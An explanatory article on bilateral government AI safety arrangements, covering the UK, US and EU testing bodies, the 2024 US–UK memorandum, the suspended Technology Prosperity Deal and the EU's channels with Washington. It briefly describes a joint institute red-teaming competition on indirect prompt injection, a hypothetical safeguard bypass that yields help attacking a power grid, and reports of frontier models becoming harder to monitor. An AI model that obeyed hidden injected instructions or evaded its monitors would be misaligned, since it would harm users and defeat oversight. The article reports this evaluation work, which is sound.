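# Bilateral AI safety arrangements: how pairs of governments share safety information, test models and align standards

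## What a bilateral AI safety arrangement is and who runs it

A bilateral AI safety arrangement is an understanding between two governments, or between public bodies acting for them, to work together on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The two sides may test models together, share findings, warn each other when something goes wrong and align their technical standards. Nearly all of these arrangements date from 2024 or later, and they are generally not legally binding. The bodies that carry them out are only slightly older. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the institute model to November 2023, when Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes. The European Union's AI Office followed early in 2024.

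Suppose that testers at Britain's institute have early access to an American company's unreleased model. They find a way around its safeguards, and the model then gives competent help with an attack on a power grid. The institute will tell the company first, because it works with developers to fix such flaws. The American government would also want to know, as would Canada, the European Commission and anyone else whose grid is at risk. Whether the institute may tell them depends on what it promised the company in return for access, what its government has agreed with theirs, and whether the finding is too dangerous to share. A written report would be soon enough for a model due out in three months, but it may be too slow if the company already runs the model internally.

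The case is invented, but its details reflect ordinary practice. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the British institute tests leading systems before and after release, and developers use the results to strengthen their safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models.

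A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In April 2024, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute ran evaluations of public models covering cyber, chem-bio, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report*. *Pre-deployment testing* is evaluation before the developer releases the model. A *memorandum of understanding*, or MoU, is a signed statement of what governments intend to do, normally without legal force. An *incident channel* is a set of named contacts and an agreed procedure that one government uses to warn another quickly of an AI incident.

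### The three bodies and their powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office carry out most of the work in the most important bilateral arrangements. All three are public bodies that evaluate frontier models, but their legal positions differ greatly.

UK AISI began as a government taskforce in April 2023 and became an institute that November. It studies the risks of advanced AI so that governments can act on them, and it has more than 100 technical staff. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until 2026, when the government split that department's work among the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and the Cabinet Office, according to the official page for the old *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.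 It is less clear which of the three inherited the institute. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still named the old department. That month, Britain's minister for AI praised the institute's staff in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), which the Cabinet Office and the business department issued jointly.

The institute cannot make a company do anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it relies on the goodwill of the laboratories and that only legislation could change this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, reached the same view in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), calls the institute's work invaluable but warns that, under a voluntary system, a company can still withhold a new model until its launch, keep incidents to itself, or do nothing when the institute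 disputes its view that a model is safe. In the hypothetical case, the testers could find the flaw and report it, and the company could still release the model.

In October 2026, UK ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the government's 19 October amendment to the same bill more mildly, as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Much will depend on secondary legislation that ministers have not yet written, and for now the proposal gives UK AISI no power it can use.

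CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Department of Commerce. It is industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. It evaluates American and foreign models, with an emphasis on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and helps to write voluntary standards. It was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current mandate. The centre is to make "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. The mandate does not let it demand models, test results or incident reports.

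The wider American testing scheme doesn't compel companies to take part either, at least on paper. The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was voluntary and that the White House had not released it, so outsiders cannot check what the companies have agreed to do. The Commerce Department does have compulsory powers over exports, which it exercises through its Bureau of Industry and Security. CAISI works with that bureau, but the powers belong to the department, which uses them according to its own priorities.

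It has also become harder to say who runs CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who said that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head, after one director had lasted days and his successor a few months. Critics of the new arrangement fear that political staff will soften findings to suit the industry, while its defenders expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Foreign partners have the more practical concern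 of knowing whom to contact.

The same story's claim that the centre had also stopped publishing its research now looks too broad, because NIST lists a draft guide to evaluation from the centre, open for comment until February 2027, along with advice on handling incidents during training and testing. But these documents give guidance on method, and in August Congress had asked about the missing reports of results on particular models.

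The EU AI Office differs from the other bodies because it is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. Araujo and colleagues describe its mandate as much broader and stronger than those of the British and American institutes, which is true for general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, so the paper slightly overstates the Office's role when it says that the Office regulates the whole AI market in the Union. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission may demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself (with access to the source code if necessary), and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 101, it can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.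 The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

The EU AI Office can compel companies, UK AISI cannot, and CAISI has no such power in its mandate. But the EU AI Act's duties attach only to models that a company places on the EU market, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Act is therefore weakest for models that nobody outside the company has used yet, which are the focus of UK AISI's best-known work. Companies have voluntarily given UK AISI access to such models, whereas EU law can require access only later, if at all.

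A company's government can also interrupt access that depends on the company's goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked American laboratories to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had done their own reviews, and British access returned only after 17 days. Britain had no law it could use to prevent this.

### The renamings

Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, the government said that the new name better described what the team had always done, and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministerial letter, UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, said that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, which the department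 was handling through other programmes. If the statement is right, the change was mainly one of presentation. It signalled to Washington, among others, that the British testers worked on national security and had no interest in policing what chatbots say.

The American change in June 2025 was sharper in tone. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticized censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the change as a further sign that the Trump administration put innovation first. But the center kept the evaluations, which cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and overlap heavily with the British list. The two institutes' technical work had about as much in common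 at the end of 2025 as before.

CAISI's mandate now also includes representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards. This has little effect on its link with UK AISI, which is not a regulator. It is harder to reconcile with the EU link, because the EU AI Office exists to enforce the kind of rule that CAISI has instructions to resist.

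The 2026 renaming matters less. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported at the end of September that President Trump had decided the government would call AI "Super Intelligence", and by mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI. The task list on its website is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's joint work with Britain uses the older names.

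### Why governments wanted the links

The MPs' committee notes that most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. The unreleased models UK AISI most wants to see come from American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Even an excellent testing institute in a country without a frontier developer can't test such models before release unless the companies and their home government are willing.

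Harms from AI can spread beyond the countries where it is developed. Narayan argued in his October speech that no single country can deal with them, and pointed to capable, openly distributed models that anyone can run anywhere. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that such models, which are increasingly Chinese, are hard to control once released. This argument supports international cooperation in general better than it supports an agreement between any particular pair of countries. If a Chinese company has already published a model's weights, an agreement between the UK and the US does little beyond letting the two governments share assessments of how dangerous the model is.

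People who can do the tests are also scarce. UK AISI has recruited specialists at less than private-sector pay, but few governments have done so on that scale. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues put the American institute at around a dozen staff and $10 million. In November 2026, the Associated Press also gave its yearly allocation as $10 million, about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its own institute. This partly explains why the United States would want a British partner. The United States has the companies, but Britain has more of the public testers and Inspect, an evaluation toolkit that several other national institutes already use.

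The US and UK gave similar reasons when they signed the first of these agreements. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* refers to a shared pool of expertise, possible staff exchanges and a common approach to testing. The two countries also promised to seek similar partnerships with other countries.

### The main pairs

Other pairs followed within months. Araujo and colleagues record a British partnership with Canada and a technical dialogue between the American institute and the EU AI Office. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart. The table lists the main pairs by date.

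| Pair | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK | April 2024 | Memorandum of understanding that the US commerce secretary and the UK technology secretary signed |
| UK–Canada | May 2024 | Partnership on the science of AI safety |
| US–EU | July 2024 | Technical dialogue between the US institute and the EU AI Office |
| EU–Singapore | November 2024 | Administrative arrangement between the EU AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
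| UK–Australia | May 2026 | Agreement between the two institutes on evaluation practice and research findings |
| US–China | 2026 | Incident channel between the two governments |

The US–China arrangement differs from the others, whose partners broadly trust each other and usually have specialist bodies that are obvious counterparts. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues could not identify such a body in China; a Chinese AI Safety Network existed, but its links to the government were weak. The US and China have agreed on a way to warn each other, which requires much less trust than letting the other side test an unreleased model.

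The pairs do four kinds of practical work, though no pair does all four equally. In *testing*, two institutes examine the same model or divide the examination between them. In *information sharing*, the two sides exchange results, methods, threat reports and incident reports. *Urgent warnings* go through an incident channel and must arrive in time to act on. Work on *standards* is slower. Officials may draw up a crosswalk, a table that matches each requirement in one country's framework to its counterpart in the other's. In the most ambitious version, each country accepts the other's tests or certificates, which lawyers call mutual recognition.

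## What the US–UK and UK–Canada agreements say and how firmly they bind

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed the US–UK memorandum on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), published the next day, "summarises key elements" of the memorandum. The publicly known undertakings cover testing, information sharing and standards. The summary doesn't mention confidentiality, urgent warnings, disagreements between the two sides or how either can leave, though the full memorandum may cover them.

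### The undertakings of 2024

Every undertaking in the note is something the institutes or their governments "intend" to do, but some are much firmer than others.

The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including their methods, infrastructure and processes. An evaluation's result depends on the testers' choices. If British testers give a model ten attempts at a hacking task and American testers give it one, they will report different success rates for the same model, and neither government can rely on the other's figure without repeating the work. The stated aim is an "interoperable" programme, in which each side can use what the other produces. Two weeks later, Donelan told Parliament in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024) that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches and working on suites of evaluations together.

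Outsiders can most easily check the promise of at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". This set a low bar, because anyone can test a public model without the company's agreement. The institutes had gone well beyond it by December 2024, when the AI Security Institute announced a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 before its release. That test depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and nothing in the published undertakings required it.

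The two institutes also intend to do technical research together, to advance knowledge of frontier models and to "facilitate sociotechnical policy alignment on AI safety and security". The second aim seems to mean bringing the two governments' policies closer on how AI affects people and institutions, though it is hard to see how anyone could tell when they had achieved it. The US had a new administration with different views on AI within a year, so this is probably the most outdated part of the memorandum. The institutes promised only to "explore" staff exchanges, which they could do without exchanging any staff.

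Information sharing is the broadest undertaking and the most heavily qualified. The institutes intend to share "across the breadth of their activities", but in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts. The mention of contracts matters because a company can make confidentiality a condition of giving UK AISI early access. In the invented power grid case, UK AISI's promise of secrecy to the developer would take precedence over its promise to share with Washington. Each institute may therefore share only what it was already free to share, and neither gains a right to receive anything.

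Finally, the two governments intend to seek similar partnerships elsewhere and to work with others on international standards for testing.

### The AI clause of the Technology Prosperity Deal

President Trump and Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It is also a memorandum of understanding, but it covers nuclear energy and quantum computing as well as AI. The White House has published the full text as a *Memorandum of Understanding* between the US and British governments. One clause commits the two institutes to a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" through best practices in metrology and standards development, a better understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities, and exchanges of talent.

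Metrology, the science of measurement, includes the study of how two laboratories can measure the same object and get the same number. For AI models, that is close to what the 2024 memorandum called a shared approach to evaluations. The term "metrology" comes from the vocabulary of NIST, CAISI's parent body, which has long set measurement standards for American industry. The interest in frontier capabilities also carried over from 2024. The commitment to staff exchanges became firmer, since the institutes had previously agreed to explore them and the clause now has them "exchanging talent".

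The clause omits two of the earlier undertakings, the joint test and the general promise to share information. The stated purpose also changed. The word "safety" appears only once in the deal, in the passage on nuclear energy.

The deal's vocabulary matters less than it may seem, because both institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names and kept their evaluations. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership, which is a fair description of the clause. The lack of a promise to share information would matter more if the deal had replaced the 2024 memorandum, but the two governments wrote that they did not intend it to alter or affect existing agreements. A lawyer might question whether "agreements" includes a non-binding memorandum, but nothing in the deal revokes the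 2024 text.

The clause's position mattered more than its wording, because whatever happened to the wider deal would also happen to the clause. In 2024 AI safety had its own document. In 2025 the institutes' partnership was the last of eight items on AI, listed below exports of chips and data centres, in a deal that also covered reactor licensing and 6G.

### The terms on which the deal operates

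The deal creates no legally binding obligations, and its short final sections make clear how little it requires. The wording reflects this by calling the two governments "Participants" who have reached "understandings", where a treaty would refer to parties and obligations. Nothing commits either government to spend money. If the institutes want to exchange staff, each has to pay the salaries from its own budget, which is a real constraint for a centre as small as CAISI.

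Unusually, the deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the US–UK Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. The text sets no date and does not define substantive progress or say who decides whether it has been made, so either government can take the view that the condition has not been met. Two other deadlines start only when the deal becomes operative. Ministers are then to set up a working group within six months, and to hold formal talks on progress within twelve months and every year after that.

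Either side may leave by giving written notice. If the two cannot agree on a leaving date, the deal is expected to end 180 days after the notice arrives. Because the deal creates no obligations, a government that has given notice need not do anything under it during those 180 days. In a treaty, the notice period would keep obligations in force while the other side made new plans.

### The suspension and the partial restart

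The United States suspended the deal in mid-December 2025, just under three months after signing it, without having to invoke the notice clause. According to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*, the White House's Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Britain must make "substantial progress" in trade talks before work could resume. The deal's condition for starting work is almost identical in wording, so Washington could present the suspension as an application of the text.

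The quarrel was about trade. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) described the pause as leverage to win concessions on food safety rules and industrial goods. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, an analysis from the week after the suspension, identified three disputes:

- Britain's Digital Services Tax, a 2 per cent levy on large technology companies that raises about £800 million a year, mostly from American firms.
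- British bans on chlorinated poultry and hormone-treated beef.
- The Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

Only the last of the three had much to do with AI, because American officials reportedly feared that proposed British restrictions on chatbots would constrain American companies. None concerned model testing or the conduct of either institute. Starmer's spokesman told reporters that it was "natural and normal" for countries to put their own interests first. The United States had broken no promise, so Britain had little else to say.

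The deal has resumed only in part. On 25 February 2026, Christy reported for Reuters that, according to the Financial Times, officials had tentatively restarted work on civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. A day later Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the government was still discussing "resuming work" with the Americans, and that governance and delivery timelines for the joint initiatives were also still under discussion (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible if officials had begun to talk about nuclear projects while the deal as a whole stayed suspended.

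Work on fusion did move ahead in September 2026, when the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) announced a supercomputing partnership between a British and an American laboratory and a joint statement on regulating fusion. The 2025 deal covers both subjects, but the governments dealt with them through new, separate documents. This suggests that work in one area can proceed while the wider package is stalled, if both sides want it enough.

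The trade disputes have outlasted the Starmer government. In August 2026 Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, reported an American warning that a threatened 100 per cent tariff was "not a bluff". Andy Burnham's new government was ready to discuss the tax. At the end of October Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, still called the deal's revival partial, with no settlement on the tax or online safety. She also asked whether Britain would give up some of its power to regulate technology companies to get the deal back. On this evidence, the nuclear and fusion work has restarted, but the status of the AI clause remains unresolved.

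### Whether the institutes stopped working together

The suspension does not seem to have stopped the institutes' joint research. In March 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of a public competition to hijack AI agents through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Three of the paper's authors worked at CAISI and two at UK AISI. CAISI also named UK AISI as a partner in a blog post, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, three months after the White House suspended the deal meant to advance the institutes' partnership.

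According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection, the security firm Gray Swan built the competition with both institutes and several developers, and it ran longer, with rounds from the last quarter of 2025 until August 2026. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced evaluation agreements with both institutes.

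This is decent evidence, but it covers only part of what the institutes do. A paper published in March may rest on work from the previous autumn. A private firm ran the competition, and both institutes could have joined it without a bilateral agreement. Microsoft's agreements show two governments dealing with the same company, which doesn't establish that they deal with each other. Officials mostly share test results and warnings about particular models in private, so outsiders would not see a slowdown there. The safest conclusion is that the White House did not order its testers to break off contact with the British, and that public research continued much as before.

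Fattahi roughly expected this, arguing that the suspension would not end cooperation on AI safety but would remove the structure meant to deepen it (the ministerial working group and the annual talks). The absence of that structure may explain why the visible joint work of 2026 looks like a continuation of earlier projects. There is no sign of the talent exchange that the 2025 clause promised.

The UK and US governments have also formed an AI partnership between their defence ministries. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported in September that it joins the British Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They are to develop AI and autonomous systems that the two countries' forces can use together, partly to protect critical infrastructure. At the time of the report,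 the British government had published no detailed timetable, spending commitment or list of projects. The partnership is about using AI, and any testing it involves would check whether a military system is reliable enough to deploy, so it does not replace the institutes' work on the dangers of commercial models.

### The UK–Canada partnership

Britain and Canada announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three priorities: standards, information sharing and technical cooperation between UK AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

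In the section on information, the UK and Canada say they intend to improve their arrangements for sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Its members already exchange secret material, so the UK and Canada do not have to build a secure system or agree on handling rules from scratch. The published US–UK undertakings have no equivalent line. The UK and the US could still send AI reports through the same channels, but British and Canadian officials have it in writing that AI findings belong there.

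The renewed UK–Canada partnership is cautious about testing. The two countries' institutes will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, but more than two years into the partnership they are still only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The US and UK had promised in 2024 to carry out a test, though an easy one.

| Subject | US–UK, April 2024 | US–UK, September 2025 | UK–Canada, October 2026 |
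|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Develop a shared approach | Work towards best practices in metrology | Hold regular exchanges on methods |
| Joint tests | At least one, on a public model | Nothing in the AI clause | Explore coordinated evaluations |
| Staff exchanges | Explore | Exchange talent | Explore |
| Information sharing | All activities, within laws and contracts | Nothing general in the AI clause | Better arrangements, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
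| Standards | Work with other governments on international standards | Best practices in standards development | Interoperable standards that each side can recognise |
| Legal force | Not stated in the summary | None, expressly | Not stated in the announcement |
| Leaving | Not stated in the summary | Written notice, 180 days by default | Not stated in the announcement |

The Canadian partnership has one advantage over the Technology Prosperity Deal, which is that its announcement does not make it conditional on anything else. A trade dispute between Britain and Canada over cheese or beef would not automatically put their AI work in question. The same seems to be true of the agreement with Australia and of the joint statement with Germany that the AI Security Institute announced in June 2026.

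### What legal force would change

Governments have good reasons to prefer non-binding texts for this work, including speed. The US–UK memorandum came five months after the two countries announced their institutes. Peter Kyle, Britain's business secretary, told a Brussels conference in June 2026 that the Technology Prosperity Deal took three months to make. The United States had suspended that deal about three months after signing it. Martuscelli (2026), in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, reported that Kyle wanted a similar deal with the European Union and thought a faster pace would be crucial.

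A treaty takes longer to conclude than a memorandum. In the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and in Britain the government normally has to lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Donelan informed Parliament of the 2024 memorandum after she had signed it. An American president can make some binding agreements without the Senate, but lawyers on both sides would still go over every line. In 2024 the institutes were also only a few months old and did not yet know what they would need from each other. The memorandum's loose wording has since proved useful, as the cooperation has continued through a change of president and new names for both institutes. A text with precise duties for a "US AI Safety Institute" might not have survived either change.

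The other common argument for non-binding agreements is that they encourage candour. Testers may be more willing to share a rough, early result if nobody can later cite it as meeting or breaching a duty. This is plausible but very hard to check, and the opposite may be true. Testers are usually held back by promises of confidentiality to companies, and a binding agreement could make those promises easier to handle by guaranteeing that the receiving government will protect the information. The published 2024 undertakings do not change these confidentiality contracts.

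Under a non-binding agreement, either side can stop cooperating at any time, for any reason. This mainly disadvantages the weaker partner. Fattahi observed that the United States treats Britain as one partner among many, while Britain has far fewer alternatives. Britain would therefore gain little by threatening to suspend AI cooperation until Washington changed its farm policy.

If the Technology Prosperity Deal had been a treaty with the same starting condition, it probably would still have been suspended, because Washington could still have said that trade talks had not progressed far enough. Without that condition, a binding 180-day notice period would have kept the deal going until the middle of June 2026, which would have helped officials trying to plan joint work. But it would not have obliged either institute to do anything in particular, since no court or arbitrator could say whether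 a government had done enough "improving understanding". The link to trade did more damage than the lack of legal force, and governments can avoid such links without a treaty. The 2024 memorandum was not tied to trade, and the research that grew out of it continued.

Even if these texts had been binding, they would not have prevented the White House's September 2026 request to keep new models from UK AISI, which has since been reversed, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request broke none of the published undertakings, since the 2024 memorandum promised a joint test of a public model and the 2025 clause promised no test. Protecting British access would have required the United States to promise not to interfere when its companies share unreleased models with a foreign institute, and neither published text contains such a promise.

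## The European Union's channels with the United States and other partners

The United States promised to cooperate with the European Union on AI within days of signing its memorandum with Britain. The promise was much weaker than the memorandum, and the forum that produced it has since stopped working. The EU AI Office has a fuller arrangement with Singapore than it ever had with the United States. British testers could probably help the office most, but it has only the prospect of a broad digital partnership with Britain in 2027.

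### The Trade and Technology Council and the dialogue of 2024

The Trade and Technology Council was a forum in which American cabinet members and European commissioners coordinated trade and technology policy. The two sides set it up in 2021 and held six ministerial meetings, the last in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. AI was one of many subjects. According to the White House's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the Leuven meeting also dealt with 6G, semiconductors, biotechnology, green public procurement and charging points for heavy lorries.

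By then the leaders of the EU AI Office and the US institute had briefed each other on their mandates. In Leuven the two bodies committed to a "Dialogue" in which their scientists would exchange information on benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends. The governments also expected the Dialogue to help with the Council's joint roadmap on evaluation tools. The passage on AI doesn't mention staff exchanges or a joint test, even an easy one like the test in that week's US–UK memorandum.

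The same ministers already had a joint early warning mechanism for disruptions in semiconductor supply. It had proved useful for monitoring the gallium and germanium markets, and they intended to extend it for three years. The United States and the EU could therefore agree on a warning system when both wanted one, but the passage on AI includes no equivalent for dangerous models.

The dialogue began on 11 July 2024 at the Commerce Department in Washington. NIST director Laurie Locascio and Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, opened it, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024). The directors of the two AI bodies, Elizabeth Kelly and Lucilla Sioli, led the technical discussion. The Americans brought experts from the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric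 Administration and the State Department. The European side included the Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

The three topics were government computing infrastructure, watermarking and "AI for societal good". In practice, the last of these meant weather modelling, which is why the weather forecasters attended. Watermarking means marking AI-generated content so that people or software can recognise it. Academics and civil society groups joined a session on this topic. Afterwards the two bodies expressed a shared interest in watermarking tools and in more scientific exchange on the risks of synthetic content, and they repeated their ambition to build an international network of institutes.

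Kelly and Sioli touched on "key risks", but testing frontier models was not one of their three main topics. Watermarking helps counter deepfakes but has no bearing on whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. Five months after the discussion, the British and American institutes announced their joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1.

The EU AI Office could not have done such a test in 2024. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues noted in *Looking Ahead*, a March 2025 policy brief from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that the Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. A modest agenda was reasonable because the Office had hardly any testers and also had rules to write.

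### Whether a channel to CAISI still exists

The Council has not met at ministerial level since Leuven. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race*, a November 2026 survey of the Union's AI links with twelve countries, described the Council as no longer active (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026).

The meeting of July 2024 also looks like the last technical dialogue between the EU AI Office and the American institute. There is no public record of a working channel between the Office and CAISI in late 2026, and neither body appears to have announced regular meetings, named contacts or an agreement to exchange results. Their officials may well still talk, because both sides belong to the International Network, as the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* points out, and their staff can meet there. But a group of ten members is poorly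 suited to sharing a sensitive finding about one company's model.

The Commission has tried to replace the Council. Blablová and colleagues report that in April 2026 it was in talks with Washington about a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets. In June the German news item *EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026) cited a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, would lead a dialogue with Washington about the EU's digital cases against American companies. It isn't clear whether this was the dialogue under discussion in April, but officials who meet to argue about legal cases are unlikely to compare test results. The talks also did little to ease tensions, and by late July the United States had opened a trade investigation of the EU after European fines on large technology companies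 (Euronews, *États-Unis*, 2026).

Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, recommended regular policy dialogue so that each side would understand the other's approach and avoid surprises. They also recommended joint scenario planning and joint assessments of AI security risks. They probably would not have proposed these measures in April 2026 if good versions already existed. But the paper is mainly about export controls on chips, so it is only indirect evidence about the two AI bodies.

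### Why the American link is so thin

One reason is that the EU AI Office regulates American companies. If CAISI found that an American model's safeguards were weak and told the Office, the Office could use the finding to restrict the model or fine its developer. CAISI would then have helped a foreign regulator build a case against an American company, against the spirit of its own mandate, and developers who work with it voluntarily might be less willing to agree to further tests.

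This can't be the whole explanation, because when the Biden administration agreed to the dialogue in Leuven in April 2024, both sides knew that the EU AI Office would enforce the AI Act. Washington's attitude to European rules has changed since then. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. President Trump has accused Brussels of using Silicon Valley as a piggy bank, according to Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*. Washington also opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

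Scott, who ran workshops on the relationship, thinks the deeper problem is a loss of trust that did not begin with technology. For many European officials, the turning point was the White House's unsuccessful attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026. He argues that political rhetoric now hampers work on supposedly apolitical digital subjects, even though the two sides' AI policies are gradually moving closer. *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules, says EU tech chief* (AFP, 2026) reports that Virkkunen made a related point in September, playing down the regulatory gap and pointing to the policing that American courts do. If they are right, the obstacle is political, and better relations could remove it faster than new laws would.

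Calcara and Meyers are less inclined to blame one administration, arguing that coordination on AI and national security was also limited under President Biden. His "AI diffusion rule" on chip exports put Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states under stricter licensing than other EU members, despite their support for American security policy. They add that the EU lacks a unified position on China, which makes it harder for Washington to work with.

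The Commission's own powers have also made the American link less necessary. The EU can question AI companies about safety incidents under its own law, which Britain cannot do. In the autumn of 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

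But these questions came after the incidents had been reported around the world. A channel between governments would be most useful earlier, when one government knows something that the other and the public do not. The inquiries may also make the link with CAISI harder to rebuild, since each is another European demand on an American company.

The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, suggests two ways around the obstacle. The first is for Europeans to stop calling the work "AI safety" and present it as cybersecurity, children's safety or protection against catastrophic risk, all of which still have support in Washington. The label probably matters, since CAISI's evaluations continued after "safety" was dropped from its name, but the EU AI Office would still be a regulator. The second is for the Office to deal with American states, particularly California, where large developers must report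 critical safety incidents to a state agency. That agency could be a useful contact, but it would still have no access to federal test results, and the Trump administration is trying to override state AI laws that conflict with its own policy.

### The appeal at Evian

In June 2026 the EU needed a channel to Washington and had to improvise one. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models, after an order from the US Commerce Department on national security grounds. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that on 14 June the Commission said it was still assessing the practical effect on European users and warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. A day later Virkkunen said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation on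 powerful new models.

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen raised the matter at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June. "The U.S. and EU need to be strong partners in AI," she told an audience that included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. She argued that each side uses the other's technology, that their financial systems are connected, and that both gain if European citizens and companies can safely use the best models.

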